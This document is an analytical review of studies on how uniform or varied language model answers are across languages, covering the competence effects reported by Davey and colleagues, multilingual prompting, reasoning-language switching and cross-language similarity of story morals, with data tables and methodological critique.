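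Resource level, tokenisation cost and morphology had no significant effect in the first two versions. This is fairly convincing for tokenisation cost, because the estimates are close to zero. It is less convincing for resource level, whose estimates in the second version were 0.012 to 0.020, or roughly a third to a half of the effect of competence. With only 12 languages, an effect of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. Resource level did become significant, at 0.024 to 0.031, when Davey and colleagues rescaled competence within each language. They do not consider that result robust, because the rescaling removes the differences between languages from competence, leaving them to be attributed to resource level. They therefore found no clear effect of resource level, but their results do not rule one out.

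Studies of English have found a similar pattern between models. Zhang and colleagues report that larger models give less diverse answers than smaller ones, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that the share of unique answers falls as models get larger. The Aya Expanse models, which were tuned for multilingual use, also fit the pattern, since their answers were less varied than those of the OLMo 2 and Mistral models in most languages. Davey and colleagues infer that uniformity may grow as developers improve their models' coverage of other languages. That is plausible, but their study only observed existing models and did not measure how a model's answers change when it gets better at a language.

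### What this shows about dominant languages

Suppose two models translate into Polish with scores of 40 and 50, and into Italian with scores of 50 and 60. In both languages, the weaker model has a gap of 0.15 and the stronger one a gap of 0.25, so the stronger model is more uniform within each language. But both models are better at Italian than at Polish, and neither is more uniform in Italian. The average gap is 0.20 in each language, so comparing the two languages shows no effect of competence.

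The real data look similar in this respect. When Davey and colleagues averaged competence and the gap over all models in each language, the rank correlation between them was practically zero (0.06), so the languages that models handle best on average don't tend to have the largest gaps. The competence effect appears across different models answering in the same language.

The regression is a little more informative than the invented example, because the term u(m) removes part of the difference between generally uniform and generally varied models. Some of the estimate may therefore come from models giving more uniform answers in languages where they are unusually strong for their general level. Davey and colleagues do not report a version with competence rescaled within each model, which would separate the two patterns. Even that version would describe a model's strengths relative to other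 models, and would not predict which of two languages gets more varied answers.

The competence finding is also limited because the regression leaves out English, the most dominant language. The competence test consists of translating from English, so no model has a score for English itself.

English is included in the simple comparison of average gaps, but its rank depends on the measure. The table gives the within-model gap, averaged over all 23 models, for seven of the 13 languages.

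| Language | OpenAI | BGE-M3 | Qwen3-Embedding | Shared four-character runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.270 | 0.188 | 0.270 | 0.142 |
| English | 0.251 | 0.156 | 0.203 | 0.174 |
| Spanish | 0.225 | 0.155 | 0.230 | 0.182 |
| Catalan | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.240 | 0.141 |
| Polish | 0.213 | 0.170 | 0.214 | 0.139 |
| Chinese | 0.209 | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| Basque | 0.076 | 0.049 | 0.107 | 0.001 |
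| *Rank of English among the 13* | 2nd | 6th | joint 7th | 3rd |

English has a larger gap than Polish with the OpenAI embeddings and the character measure, and a smaller one with the other two embedding models. Catalan, which has far fewer speakers than English, has a larger gap than English on two of the four measures. Basque ranks last on every measure, and no other language keeps the same rank throughout. With Basque excluded, the three embedding models rank the languages in roughly the same order (correlations of 0.76 to 0.85), but the character measure ranks them quite differently (0.38).

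For these reasons, the study does not show whether a given model's answers are more uniform in English or in Polish.

### Direct comparisons between languages

A better test would put the same questions to the same model in several languages, including one in which the model is known to be strong. Davey and colleagues offer a partial example with the Qwen models, which were trained on a great deal of Chinese text and whose answers varied little in Chinese. This result fits the idea that models are most uniform in their dominant languages, but the Chinese prompts differed from those in other languages, so their topics could also explain it. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* also supports the idea, with its finding that models give less varied answers when they reason in Chinese than in most other languages.

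Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models on the same items in different languages. In their benchmark, RandomBench, models have to choose at random among equally good options, such as the two sides of a coin or four identical roses. Half of the 200 items are text only and half include an image. Seven models answered each item 50 times at temperature 1.0, without writing out any reasoning. The score is normalised entropy, which is 1 if a model picks all options equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one.

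When asked to pick a shape, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, chose the green star 50 times out of 50 in Chinese and 38 times in English. When asked to pick a whole number from −10 to 10, it always gave the same number in Chinese, but scored 0.73 in English. On both tasks, its answers were more uniform in Chinese, presumably one of its strongest languages. The pattern is less consistent across all seven models.

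| Model | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Images, English | Images, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.784 | 0.179 | 0.673 | 0.226 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.614 | 0.454 | 0.583 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.754 | 0.649 | 0.462 | 0.477 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.778 | 0.542 | 0.682 | 0.447 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.597 | 0.469 | 0.270 | 0.316 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.492 | 0.486 | 0.283 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.068 | 0.465 |

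On the text items, all seven models were less random in Chinese than in English, although the difference was tiny for Gemini and Claude. If models were less random in their dominant language, the four from American companies should have been less random in English. Something about Chinese, or about the Chinese versions of the items, seems a more likely cause. On the image items, five of the seven models were more random in Chinese. In the shape task, Claude always picked the triangle in English but split its choices between the star and the triangle in Chinese.

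In the coin toss, which Zheng and colleagues also ran in French and Spanish, a single model's results can change greatly with the language. GPT 5.1 gave the more frequent side 54% of the time in Chinese, 84% in English and 98% in Spanish. The averages over the seven models are closer together, at 71% in French, 78% in English and Spanish, and 81% in Chinese. In fifty tosses of a fair coin, the more frequent side would come up about 56% of the time. On average, then, the models are far from random in all four languages, and English does not stand out. The task is also very different from open-ended writing, because the model picks from a short list and is explicitly told to be random.

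Debates are closer to ordinary writing. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debate 71 motions in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, with the same motions and model roles in every language. Lai scored each argument by its similarity to the closest earlier argument in the same debate. The score combines a model's repetition of itself with its repetition of the other three, and it cannot distinguish a repeated point from a rebuttal that restates the argument it attacks.

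Chinese debates were more repetitive than English ones by 0.047 to 0.053, depending on the embedding model, and the difference was positive for all four models. For the other four languages, the direction of the difference depended on the embedding model. They scored as less repetitive than English with BGE-M3 and more repetitive with two others. When Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and measured them again with BGE-M3, the difference fell from 0.047 to 0.009. It was 0.014 when the English debates had also been translated into another language and back. Most of the original difference therefore came from the form of the Chinese text or from how the embedding model handles it, and only a small part came from the arguments.

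The debates give little support to the idea that dominance explains the Chinese result. With BGE-M3, the difference between Chinese and English was largest for the model from the French company Mistral (0.061), smaller for the Chinese model DeepSeek (0.048), and smallest for GPT-5.5 (0.034). Lai also found that asking for new arguments reduced repetition in every language but did not significantly narrow the difference between Chinese and English.

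Two narrower tests also found repetition outside English. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined character names in stories that 20 models wrote in four languages, including English and Spanish. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from the same set of stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, the rate expected if names were drawn from about 14 equally common ones. Which names recurred depended on both the model and the language. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) asked models for random numbers from 1 to 100 and found that each often repeated a few numbers, some of which stayed the same when the language changed.

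The direct comparisons provide much stronger support for the claim that models give uniform answers in every language than for the claim that each model is most uniform in its dominant language. Only Chinese repeatedly shows signs of extra uniformity, even in models for which it is probably not the dominant language.

### Whether variety in weak languages is only broken text

One objection to the competence finding is that competent models seem more uniform only because their answers make sense, while weaker models' incoherent text is mistaken for variety.

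Davey and colleagues found that the seemingly very diverse answers from Gemma 3 270M and Gemma 3 1B in Japanese and Basque were incoherent strings of characters. All eight pairs of models that were less alike than pairs of people included either Gemma 3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest models in their families. For one German prompt, Gemma 3 270M returned nothing 50 times in a row.

Davey and colleagues checked whether such failures produce the competence effect. They used a program called GlotLID to identify the language of every answer, and excluded the 22 combinations in which fewer than 80% of answers were in the right language. The effect should have shrunk if these failures caused it, but it grew slightly, from about 0.04 to 0.044.

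In their other check, they kept all the combinations and added the share of answers in the right language as a factor. The effect of competence fell by about 40% with the OpenAI embeddings and by nearly 30% with the other two, but it remained significant in all three embedding spaces. The share itself had a clear effect, with answers more uniform when more of them were in the right language. Failures to stay in the language therefore seem to account for part of the pattern.

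Neither check can detect bad writing in the right language, and ten confused or false Basque answers could differ from one another more than ten good ones would. The language check also has a flaw that affects the five Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning. If one of these models reached the length limit before it finished reasoning, Davey and colleagues counted its answer as in the wrong language. This happened with 1% to 19% of answers, depending on the model, so the share of answers counted as in the right language partly depends on how long a model reasons.

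A stronger check would count only the differences between good answers. Researchers have done something similar in English. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) compared small and large models from the same families. Once quality counted, the larger models generally produced more variety in meaning but slightly less varied wording. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, medium-sized models such as Llama 8B and Qwen 14B did best on a set of open-ended prompts when both quality and distinctness counted. The smallest models gave more unique answers but worse ones, and the largest gave good answers that were less distinct.

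Those studies vary model size rather than competence in a particular language, but they suggest how the result of Davey and colleagues might change. A model that improves from terrible to decent Basque could give its users more usable ideas even as its raw similarity score rises. Further improvement might or might not then reduce the number of usable ideas. The finding that better models give more similar answers has held up in the available checks, but it does not establish that their users get fewer good ideas to choose from.

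### Other limits of the evidence

Topics differ between languages, which weakens the ranking in the table of gaps and may contribute to Basque's low position. These differences weaken the competence finding much less, because every model answered the same Polish prompts and was compared with the same human answers.

The embeddings for five Qwen3 models include their reasoning text, which is a bigger problem for the competence finding because all five are among the 21 models in the regression. Davey and colleagues turned reasoning off for the translation test, so for these five models they compared competence without reasoning to the similarity of answers with it. Reasoning that always opens by restating the request would make a model look more uniform than the answers its users read. Removing the reasoning and recalculating the embeddings would settle the matter with little work.

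Some volunteers may have used a chatbot to write their OpenAssistant2 answers, though there is no evidence that they did. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced answers to three prompts for their own baseline but discarded them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. If some OpenAssistant2 volunteers did use a chatbot, their answers would probably be too similar, and the true gap between models and people would be larger than 0.200. The problem could also be worse in some languages than in others, which would distort the ranking further.

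The choice of languages is narrow. Ten of the 13 are European, and there is no Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Indonesian or any language of South Asia. Basque is the only very low-resource language, so nearly all the evidence about small languages comes from it. Basque also has no known relatives and, on average, requires the most tokens of the 13. If Swahili or Nepali behaved like Basque, that would suggest that models give more varied or more broken answers in languages where they are weak. If they behaved like Catalan, the Basque result would look like a peculiarity of one set of prompts and volunteers.

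Finally, Davey and colleagues ran their 23 models at a single temperature, and all of them are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The proprietary models that most people use are stronger in most languages, so if the competence effect extends to them, their answers should be at least as uniform. RandomBench and the debates do include proprietary models and show a good deal of repetition, but neither measured how much one model's answers to an open-ended prompt vary between attempts.

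## The view that switching language makes answers more varied

A model's most likely answer to a question may differ between English, Hebrew and Korean. Two methods are meant to use this difference to make answers more varied. *Multilingual prompting* puts the same request to a model in several languages and pools the answers. The other method keeps the prompt and answer in English and changes only the language the model reasons in before answering. In most tests, both give more varied sets of answers than repeated sampling in English. It is less clear what these results mean for someone who asks in only one language, because pooled answers can vary even when the answers within each language are all alike.

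### Pooling answers from several languages

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, start from evidence that some of a model's knowledge is accessible mainly in particular languages. They write a version of one base prompt for each of several cultures, include a cultural cue (words that point the model towards that culture), and translate each version into the matching language. The model answers each version separately. The researchers then translate the answers back and combine them into one set.

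Wang and colleagues used multilingual prompting to try to widen both the opinions that models express and their answers to factual questions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Multilingual prompting consistently produced more diverse answers than a high temperature, persona prompts (which tell the model to answer as a certain kind of person) or step-by-step recall (which asks the model for further answers one at a time). The benefit varied with the resource level of the languages and with model size. Models also invented fewer details about a culture when the prompting language matched the cultural cue, so some of the extra variety could be false if languages are added without regard to the subject.

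The diversity of a pool depends on variety within each language and on differences between languages. With k languages and n answers in each, the mean similarity of all pairs is:

pooled similarity = w × (similarity within languages) + (1 − w) × (similarity between languages), where w = (n − 1) / (kn − 1)

With five languages and three answers in each, w is 2/14, or about 0.14, so the pool's score mostly reflects how much the languages differ from one another.

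### What language adds to personas and rewording

Multilingual prompting changes both the language and the cultural cue, so its advantage over persona prompts does not show what the language alone contributes. If telling a model in English to answer as a Korean speaker had the same effect as asking it in Korean, translating the prompts would be unnecessary.

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared the two approaches on 600 questions from an English advice forum, using eight models and 12 other languages. In one condition, the model worked in the other language and Won and Hu translated its answer into English. In the second, the model answered in English as a "native speaker" of that language. The models also had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct course such as mediation. They chose confrontation 34.1%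 of the time in English without a persona, 32.3% with the persona, and 28.8% when they worked in the other language. The persona therefore reduced confrontation only about a third as much as working in the other language did.

Switching from English to other languages changed the models' choices but did not make them more varied. The less direct course was already the most common choice in English, at 52.0%, and its share rose to 57.6% in the other languages. Across all questions, choices became slightly more concentrated.

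A cleaner test of variety keeps the personas fixed and changes only the language. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) built personas from the backgrounds of 644 real writers and had three models produce metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a very boring class. In one version, every persona wrote in English. In the other, personas based on writers who had worked in their native language wrote in that language and then translated their metaphors into English. Dong and Yakura measured how close each metaphor's embedding was to the average embedding of the other metaphors on the same topic.

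All three models produced more varied pools when writing in native languages. The gain was largest for the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, whose average similarity fell from 0.698 to 0.606. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most varied pool, at 0.528, but even the least varied human group, whose members had received metaphor ideas from an AI, was more varied, at 0.457. A very high temperature increased GPT-4o mini's diversity further, but about one word in seven was then gibberish. These results concern pools from many personas, so they do not show whether one persona's answers vary more in Polish than in English.

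Translating a prompt also rewords it, and any rewording might make the answers more varied. In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on difficult science questions with one correct answer. They compared prompts in different languages with repeats of the English prompt and with English paraphrases, using the same number of attempts for each. With four attempts, Qwen2.5-72B produced at least one correct answer to 70.0% of the questions across languages, 66.7% with paraphrases and 65.9% with repeats. Two other models also did best with several languages.

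Switching language therefore seems to add variety that paraphrasing does not. The advantage disappeared when Gao and colleagues took a majority vote among the four attempts, because the extra variety included wrong answers as well as right ones. For open-ended requests, the equivalent risk is getting more ideas but also more bad ones.

### Reasoning in one language and answering in English

In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang test models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They give the model an English prompt and begin its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into a chosen language. The model then tends to continue in that language. When the reasoning ends, they insert an English sentence saying that the answer will be in English only.

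According to a language detector, 98.7% to 99.9% of the reasoning was in the intended language, depending on the model, and 95% to 99.5% of the answers were in English. These figures are averages over the 14 non-English languages, at a sampling temperature of 0.6.

The table shows results for 100 NoveltyBench prompts, with 15 answers per prompt. It gives the distinct score as a percentage, followed in brackets by quality on a scale of 0 to 100.

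| Model | English | Chinese | Hebrew | Average of 14 non-English languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6 (96.8) | 29.0 (95.5) | 41.3 (95.5) | 36.0 (95.8) |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2 (96.9) | 28.8 (95.0) | 36.9 (96.5) | 31.5 (95.8) |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0 (97.4) | 37.8 (96.2) | 43.4 (95.6) | 40.3 (95.7) |
| DeepSeek-14B | 38.3 (95.8) | 41.3 (94.7) | 49.6 (89.2) | 46.0 (93.6) |

Sets of 15 answers from Qwen3-8B contained about 4.3 different kinds when the model reasoned in English, 4.4 in Chinese and 6.2 in Hebrew. Each figure measures variety within one reasoning language, and the prompts were the same in every case. The results fit the idea that models are most uniform in their dominant languages, which for Qwen include Chinese. However, the evidence comes from one lineage, since even the fourth model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model.

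The gain is smaller on other prompts and measures. On 100 requests from Infinity-Chat, the Qwen models gave on average only 0.1 to 0.3 more kinds of answer per 15 answers in non-English languages than in English, and Qwen3-8B did slightly worse in Chinese and Russian. DeepSeek-14B still gave about one more kind. On NoveltyBench, the average cosine similarity of Qwen3-8B's answers fell only from 0.873 in English to 0.847 outside it, so they remained very similar.

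### Whether lower quality explains the gain

A model that reasons in a language it handles badly could produce poor answers that merely look different, as Davey and colleagues saw with the smallest models. Xu and Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to judge quality, with half the marks for following the instruction and half for clarity, fluency and grammar.

By a rough calculation, broken answers cannot account for most of the gain in variety for Qwen3-8B in Hebrew. If the whole drop in quality came from broken answers that scored zero, about 0.2 answers out of 15 would be broken. If broken answers still scored 50, the figure would be about 0.4. The number of different kinds of answer rose by 1.9, much more than either estimate.

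In Hebrew, however, DeepSeek-14B's quality fell by 6.7 points. The same assumptions give between 1.0 and 2.2 broken answers, compared with a gain of 1.7 kinds, so lost quality could explain most or all of that gain. It is a less likely explanation for the model's results in some other languages. In Swedish, for instance, the distinct score was 50.6, higher than in Hebrew, and quality fell by only 2.2 points.

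The pattern across the 14 non-English languages supports the same conclusion. The rank correlation between distinct score and quality, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.6 for DeepSeek-14B, and −0.1, 0.5 and 0.0 for the three Qwen models in order of size. Of these four models, only DeepSeek-14B tended to give worse answers in the languages where its answers were more varied.

This makes a real gain likely for the Qwen models on NoveltyBench, although the judge's criteria do not include accuracy or usefulness, so a fluent answer containing an invented fact could score well. The quality scores printed for the three Qwen models on Infinity-Chat are identical to their NoveltyBench scores in every language. This looks like a copying error, so the Infinity-Chat scores cannot be used as a second check.

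### Distance from English inside the model

To explain why Hebrew helps more than Chinese, Xu and Zhang looked at the models' hidden states. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the token as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over all the reasoning tokens and then over all the prompts, which left one list per language at each layer. If h(l, j) is the list for language l at layer j, its distance from English is:

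distance(l, j) = 1 − cos(h(l, j), h(English, j))

They averaged this distance over all layers and compared it with the distinct score. Answers were more varied in languages farther from English. On NoveltyBench, the correlation across the 14 languages ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 depending on the model, and the rank correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.89. In Qwen3-8B, Chinese, French, Spanish and German were fairly close to English, while Hebrew, Bulgarian and Tagalog were farther away.

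The Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, the idea that a language shapes how its speakers organise concepts, partly motivated Xu and Zhang's study. Their results do not correspond well to how closely the languages are related. Occitan, a small language of southern France, is closely related to French and Spanish, but Qwen3-8B had a distinct score of 38.9 when it reasoned in Occitan, compared with 33.9 in French and 32.3 in Spanish. In Norwegian, a relative of English, it scored 39.7.

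Resource level seems a better explanation for Occitan, since far less text exists in Occitan than in French or Spanish. Davey and colleagues found that more competent models give more uniform answers, which suggests something similar, but they compared different models in the same language, and Xu and Zhang did not measure how well each model handles each language. If a model's internal processing usually stays close to English, distance may also reflect how far the inserted phrase moves the model from its usual processing. The correlation cannot separate these explanations, because nobody varied the distance and measured the effect on the answers.

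### Mixing the languages of reasoning

In *mixed-language sampling*, Xu and Zhang have the model reason in a different language before each of the 15 answers. With this method, Qwen3-8B gave 6.6 different kinds of answer per 15 on NoveltyBench, compared with 6.2 when reasoning only in Hebrew, its best single language, and 4.3 when reasoning only in English. All four models gave more varied answers with the mixture than with English on both sets of prompts. The mixture also beat the best single language for all three Qwen models on NoveltyBench and for two of them on Infinity-Chat, but not for DeepSeek-14B on either. Mixing also avoids the need to test every language first to find the best one.

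The mixture has only one answer per language, so every pair compares two reasoning languages and w in the formula for pooled similarity is zero. For Qwen3-8B, these pairs had an average similarity of 0.828, compared with 0.847 for two answers from the same non-English language. In the other three models, the difference was between 0.006 and 0.022. Answers from different reasoning languages are therefore only slightly less alike than answers from the same one. By this measure, the mixture was also less varied than the best single language in seven of eight comparisons.

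The gain in variety does not depend on any one language. Removing a single language changed Qwen3-8B's distinct score by 2.7% on average, although the loss grew faster as more languages were removed. When Xu and Zhang increased the samples to 200 and used about 100 languages, new kinds of answer kept appearing for longer than with any of the four single languages they tried. Answers from the mix of languages at a temperature of 1.0 were about as varied as English answers at 2.0.

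*ExpLang* (2026) found a similar effect in reasoning about competition mathematics. It sorted English summaries of 12 reasoning attempts per problem into clusters. Reasoning in several languages gave 1.9 more clusters than reasoning in English on one set of problems and 2.56 more on another. Because all the summaries were in English, the extra clusters probably reflect different approaches and not just different vocabulary.

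### Cultural knowledge and values

Xu and Zhang also tested the mixture on 402 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in different countries and 282 from the World Values Survey, which asks people about their beliefs and priorities. They compared it with four alternatives, again using 15 answers per question. In one alternative, multilingual prompting, they tested the effect of the prompting language alone by translating the question into the same languages without adding cultural cues. The scores are normalised entropy on a scale of 0 to 100.

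| Model and test | English | English, temperature 1.0 | English, asked for a novel answer | Multilingual prompting | Mixed reasoning languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, everyday life | 67.9 | 68.0 | 73.3 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, everyday life | 66.7 | 67.1 | 68.4 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, everyday life | 67.5 | 69.2 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-8B, everyday life | 78.6 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
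| Qwen3-8B, values | 40.0 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, values | 31.6 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, values | 40.1 | 43.6 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, values | 52.3 | 60.1 | 54.7 | 67.2 | 73.3 |

Even without cultural cues, multilingual prompting scored higher than plain English in all eight rows, which supports the result of Wang and colleagues. Its lead was smaller for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-8B on both tests, so stronger models may have less to gain. Mixed reasoning had the highest score in seven rows. The increases can be large enough for a user to notice. On a question with four options, an increase in score from 40 to 59 raises the effective number of answers from 1.7 to 2.3.

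The simpler alternatives did better than the study's general conclusion suggests. For Qwen3-32B, adding "Please try to provide a novel answer" to the English question produced more varied values than either multilingual method. The same request also narrowly beat multilingual prompting for Qwen3-8B on values. A temperature of 1.0 is modest, so the table gives little evidence of what stronger sampling could achieve.

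Xu and Zhang did not compare the spread of answers with how people in those countries answered the survey, so a model that misunderstood some of the translated questions could appear more pluralistic.

### What someone who asks only in Hebrew receives

These experiments all pool answers across languages, but someone who uses a chatbot in Hebrew sees only its Hebrew answers. Even a pool of 15 different answers could come from a model that always gives the same answer in Hebrew.

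The Hebrew column in Xu and Zhang's study measures variety within one reasoning language, but the prompts and answers are in English. A model that reasons in Hebrew has to switch to English before it answers, and some of the extra variety compared with English reasoning may come from that switch. If so, a Hebrew speaker who receives a Hebrew answer would gain less variety than the table suggests. The closest direct evidence is from Davey and colleagues, who did not test Hebrew but found that one model's answers were more alike than different people's in all 13 of their prompting languages.

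The prompting language can also change an answer's length, which affects similarity scores. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) put 68 questions to five models. When the answer had to be in English, it averaged 268 words for Norwegian prompts and 428 for English prompts. Comparisons between prompting languages should therefore control for length.

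### The cost of the extra variety

With 15 languages, multilingual prompting takes 43 steps: 15 answers, 14 translations of the prompt and 14 translations of the answers. Someone who wants 15 ideas would need 15 answers in English anyway, so only the 28 translations are extra. If they want just one answer, 42 of the steps are unnecessary. Each translation can also introduce an error or replace a culturally specific phrase with a generic one.

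Mixed-language sampling needs no translation, but it does require inserting text into the model's reasoning. Developers can do this with open-weight models, but ordinary chatbot users usually cannot. A company running a chatbot could choose a reasoning language at random for each request. Each request would still need only one model call, and different users asking the same question would probably get more varied answers.

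Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, counted the tokens that such methods use to recall facts. Letting the model choose a language to reason in raised accuracy by 15 to 16 points over a direct answer, compared with 6 to 7 points for reasoning in the language of the question with the same number of tokens. A well-chosen language can therefore improve factual recall more than extra reasoning does. There is no comparable figure for how many good new ideas these methods produce with a given number of tokens on open-ended requests.

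## The view that a model gives much the same answer in every language

Pooling answers from several languages adds new ideas only if the content of the answers changes with the language. Another view is that the content mostly stays the same, so someone who asks in Korean gets roughly what the model would have written in English. This view concerns similarity across languages, so it could be true even of a model whose answers vary a great deal within each language.

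### Story morals in 14 languages

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models for the moral of the same stories in 14 languages. The stories are Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, including Japan's *The Woman in the Dunes* and a Dutch detective novel. Wu and Piper used translation software to put each summary into the other 13 languages, making 196 passages. For each passage, three people fluent in its language wrote a moral, giving 588 in total. Wu and Piper asked them not to use AI, and replaced about 12% of the morals because they looked too much like models' answers.

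Seven models then wrote one moral per passage. The English prompt told each model to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the matching country and to answer in the passage's language. The table shows average cosine similarities between morals for the same story, based on three embedding models.

| Author of the morals | Similarity to the same author type in other languages | Similarity to human morals in the same language |
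|---|---|---|
| People | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Aya 8B | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Aya 35B | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.47 |

Every model's morals were more alike across languages than people's, and all seven differences are statistically significant. Wu and Piper write in their main text that two small models' morals were less alike than people's, but their full results show no such model. By their count, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals for the Dutch novel mention justice, as do seven of Gemini's. Only one of the 14 human morals printed alongside mentions it. A Czech reader concluded that even an old hand can make a mistake, and a Korean reader concluded that not knowing is sometimes a remedy.

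Wu and Piper also gave GPT-4o and Gemini instructions in the language of the passage. They report that GPT-4o's morals became less varied across languages and Gemini's more varied, though both models' morals remained much more similar than those written by humans. The examples they print for a Brazilian novel show the reverse for Gemini. Its morals range from the fading of money and status (Arabic) to living in the present (Swedish) when the instructions are in English, but all 14 are about failing to face the truth or one's own faults when the instructions are in the native language. One story cannot establish the average effect, but this one shows that native-language instructions do not always produce different morals across languages.

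The models' morals also express a narrower set of values. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o label each moral with any of ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, such as security, tradition and pleasure, and then repeated the labelling with Gemini. By GPT-4o's labels, 17% of human morals express security, compared with 24% of Gemini's and 45% of GPT-4o's. Power appears in 2.7% of human morals and in at most 1.5% of either model's. The effective number of equally common values is 7.7 for people, 6.3 for Gemini and 5.9 for GPT-4o. With Gemini's labels the figures are 8.0, 7.3 and 7.0, so the models' range is narrower with both sets of labels, but by an uncertain amount.

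Those figures pool all 14 languages, so they do not separate variety within a language from differences between languages. The prompt may also explain part of the narrowing, because the models had to give values that are "widely accepted" in the culture, while people only had to give the story's central lesson.

In a survey on five of the stories, people in all 14 languages chose between pairs of morals and consistently preferred GPT-4o's more uniform morals to human ones, even those by people from their own region. Between two human morals for the same story, they slightly preferred the one from their own region. GPT-4o's morals may be popular because they probably sit near the middle of the human range, since the table shows that they resemble a human moral more closely (0.47) than two human morals resemble each other (0.43). Many readers like such an answer, but a model that gives it every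 time leaves out the rest of the range, which is a question of fairness as well as taste.

### How much of the human variety comes from language

Wu and Piper take the high cross-language similarity as a sign of possible problems with cultural sensitivity. This doesn't follow, because people who write in the same language disagree about a story's moral almost as much as people who write in different languages. Two human morals for the same story were only 0.011 more similar when both were written in the same language (p = 0.054, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). The regression table in the appendix gives 0.010 and p = 0.005, which is significant, but the effect is just as small.

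Nearly all the variety in the human-written morals therefore comes from having many authors. Each model is a single source for all 14 languages, so its morals could look more uniform than those of many people even if its answers changed with language exactly as people's do. The same objection applies to the within-language comparison by Davey and colleagues.

To isolate the effect of language, we need two similarities for each kind of author:

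effect of language = similarity within a language − similarity across languages

For people, this is the 0.011 above. For the models, the first term is missing because each wrote only one moral per passage. GPT-4o's cross-language score was 0.677. If its repeated morals in one language had an average similarity of 0.69, the effect of language would be 0.013, about the same as for people. If they averaged 0.85, the effect would be 0.17, more than fifteen times the figure for people. The cross-language score is compatible with both. The larger effect is conceivable, because a model's repeated answers typically scored above 0.8 in the English experiment by Jiang and colleagues, but that experiment used different prompts and embeddings.

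Xu and Zhang's work on reasoning languages comes closest to supplying both terms of the comparison. They found a small difference between answers from the same reasoning language and answers from different ones. That difference is close to the human figure, but the two were measured with different embedding models, and Xu and Zhang's prompts and answers were all in English.

The missing baseline also limits *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, the study of English and Norwegian prompts. Answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.83 across the four combinations of prompt and response language. Each model answered only once per combination, so we can't compare that figure with the similarity between, for example, two English answers to the same English prompt.

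Wu and Piper have good evidence that the morals GPT-4o gives in two languages differ less than the morals two people give, but not that GPT-4o is less sensitive to language than people are.

### Fairer comparisons

The simplest improvement would be to ask each model several times in each language, which would supply the missing term. Another would be to compare different models in different languages, such as GPT-4o in Polish with Gemini in Korean, and set the result against the same comparison between a Polish and a Korean reader. Both the model pair and the human pair would then differ in author and language. Wu and Piper already have the morals for this second comparison, so it would take only a new calculation.

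The gap would probably shrink but not disappear. Within a single language, the gap that Davey and colleagues found was less than half as large, but still present, when the answers came from different models instead of one. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also suggests that different models mostly put similar content into different words. Its score is close to 1 when different models' answers are nearly as similar as one model's repeated answers, with randomly paired answers as the baseline. The score was 0.905 for embeddings but only 0.341 for BLEU, which measures shared word sequences.

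A third design would have Korean-English bilinguals write the moral of a story in both languages, some weeks apart, with half starting in Korean and half in English. A second group would write the moral twice in the same language, to show how much people's answers change without a switch of language. If the first group's two morals differed much more than the second group's, and a model tested the same way showed no such gap, that would be direct evidence that the model is less sensitive to language than people are.

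On questions with right answers, researchers have already compared the influence of the model with that of the language. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, gave eight Gemma and Qwen models the same multiple-choice exam questions in 20 languages. Two accurate sets of answers will agree often simply because both are right, so they used a score that discounts this:

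agreement score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

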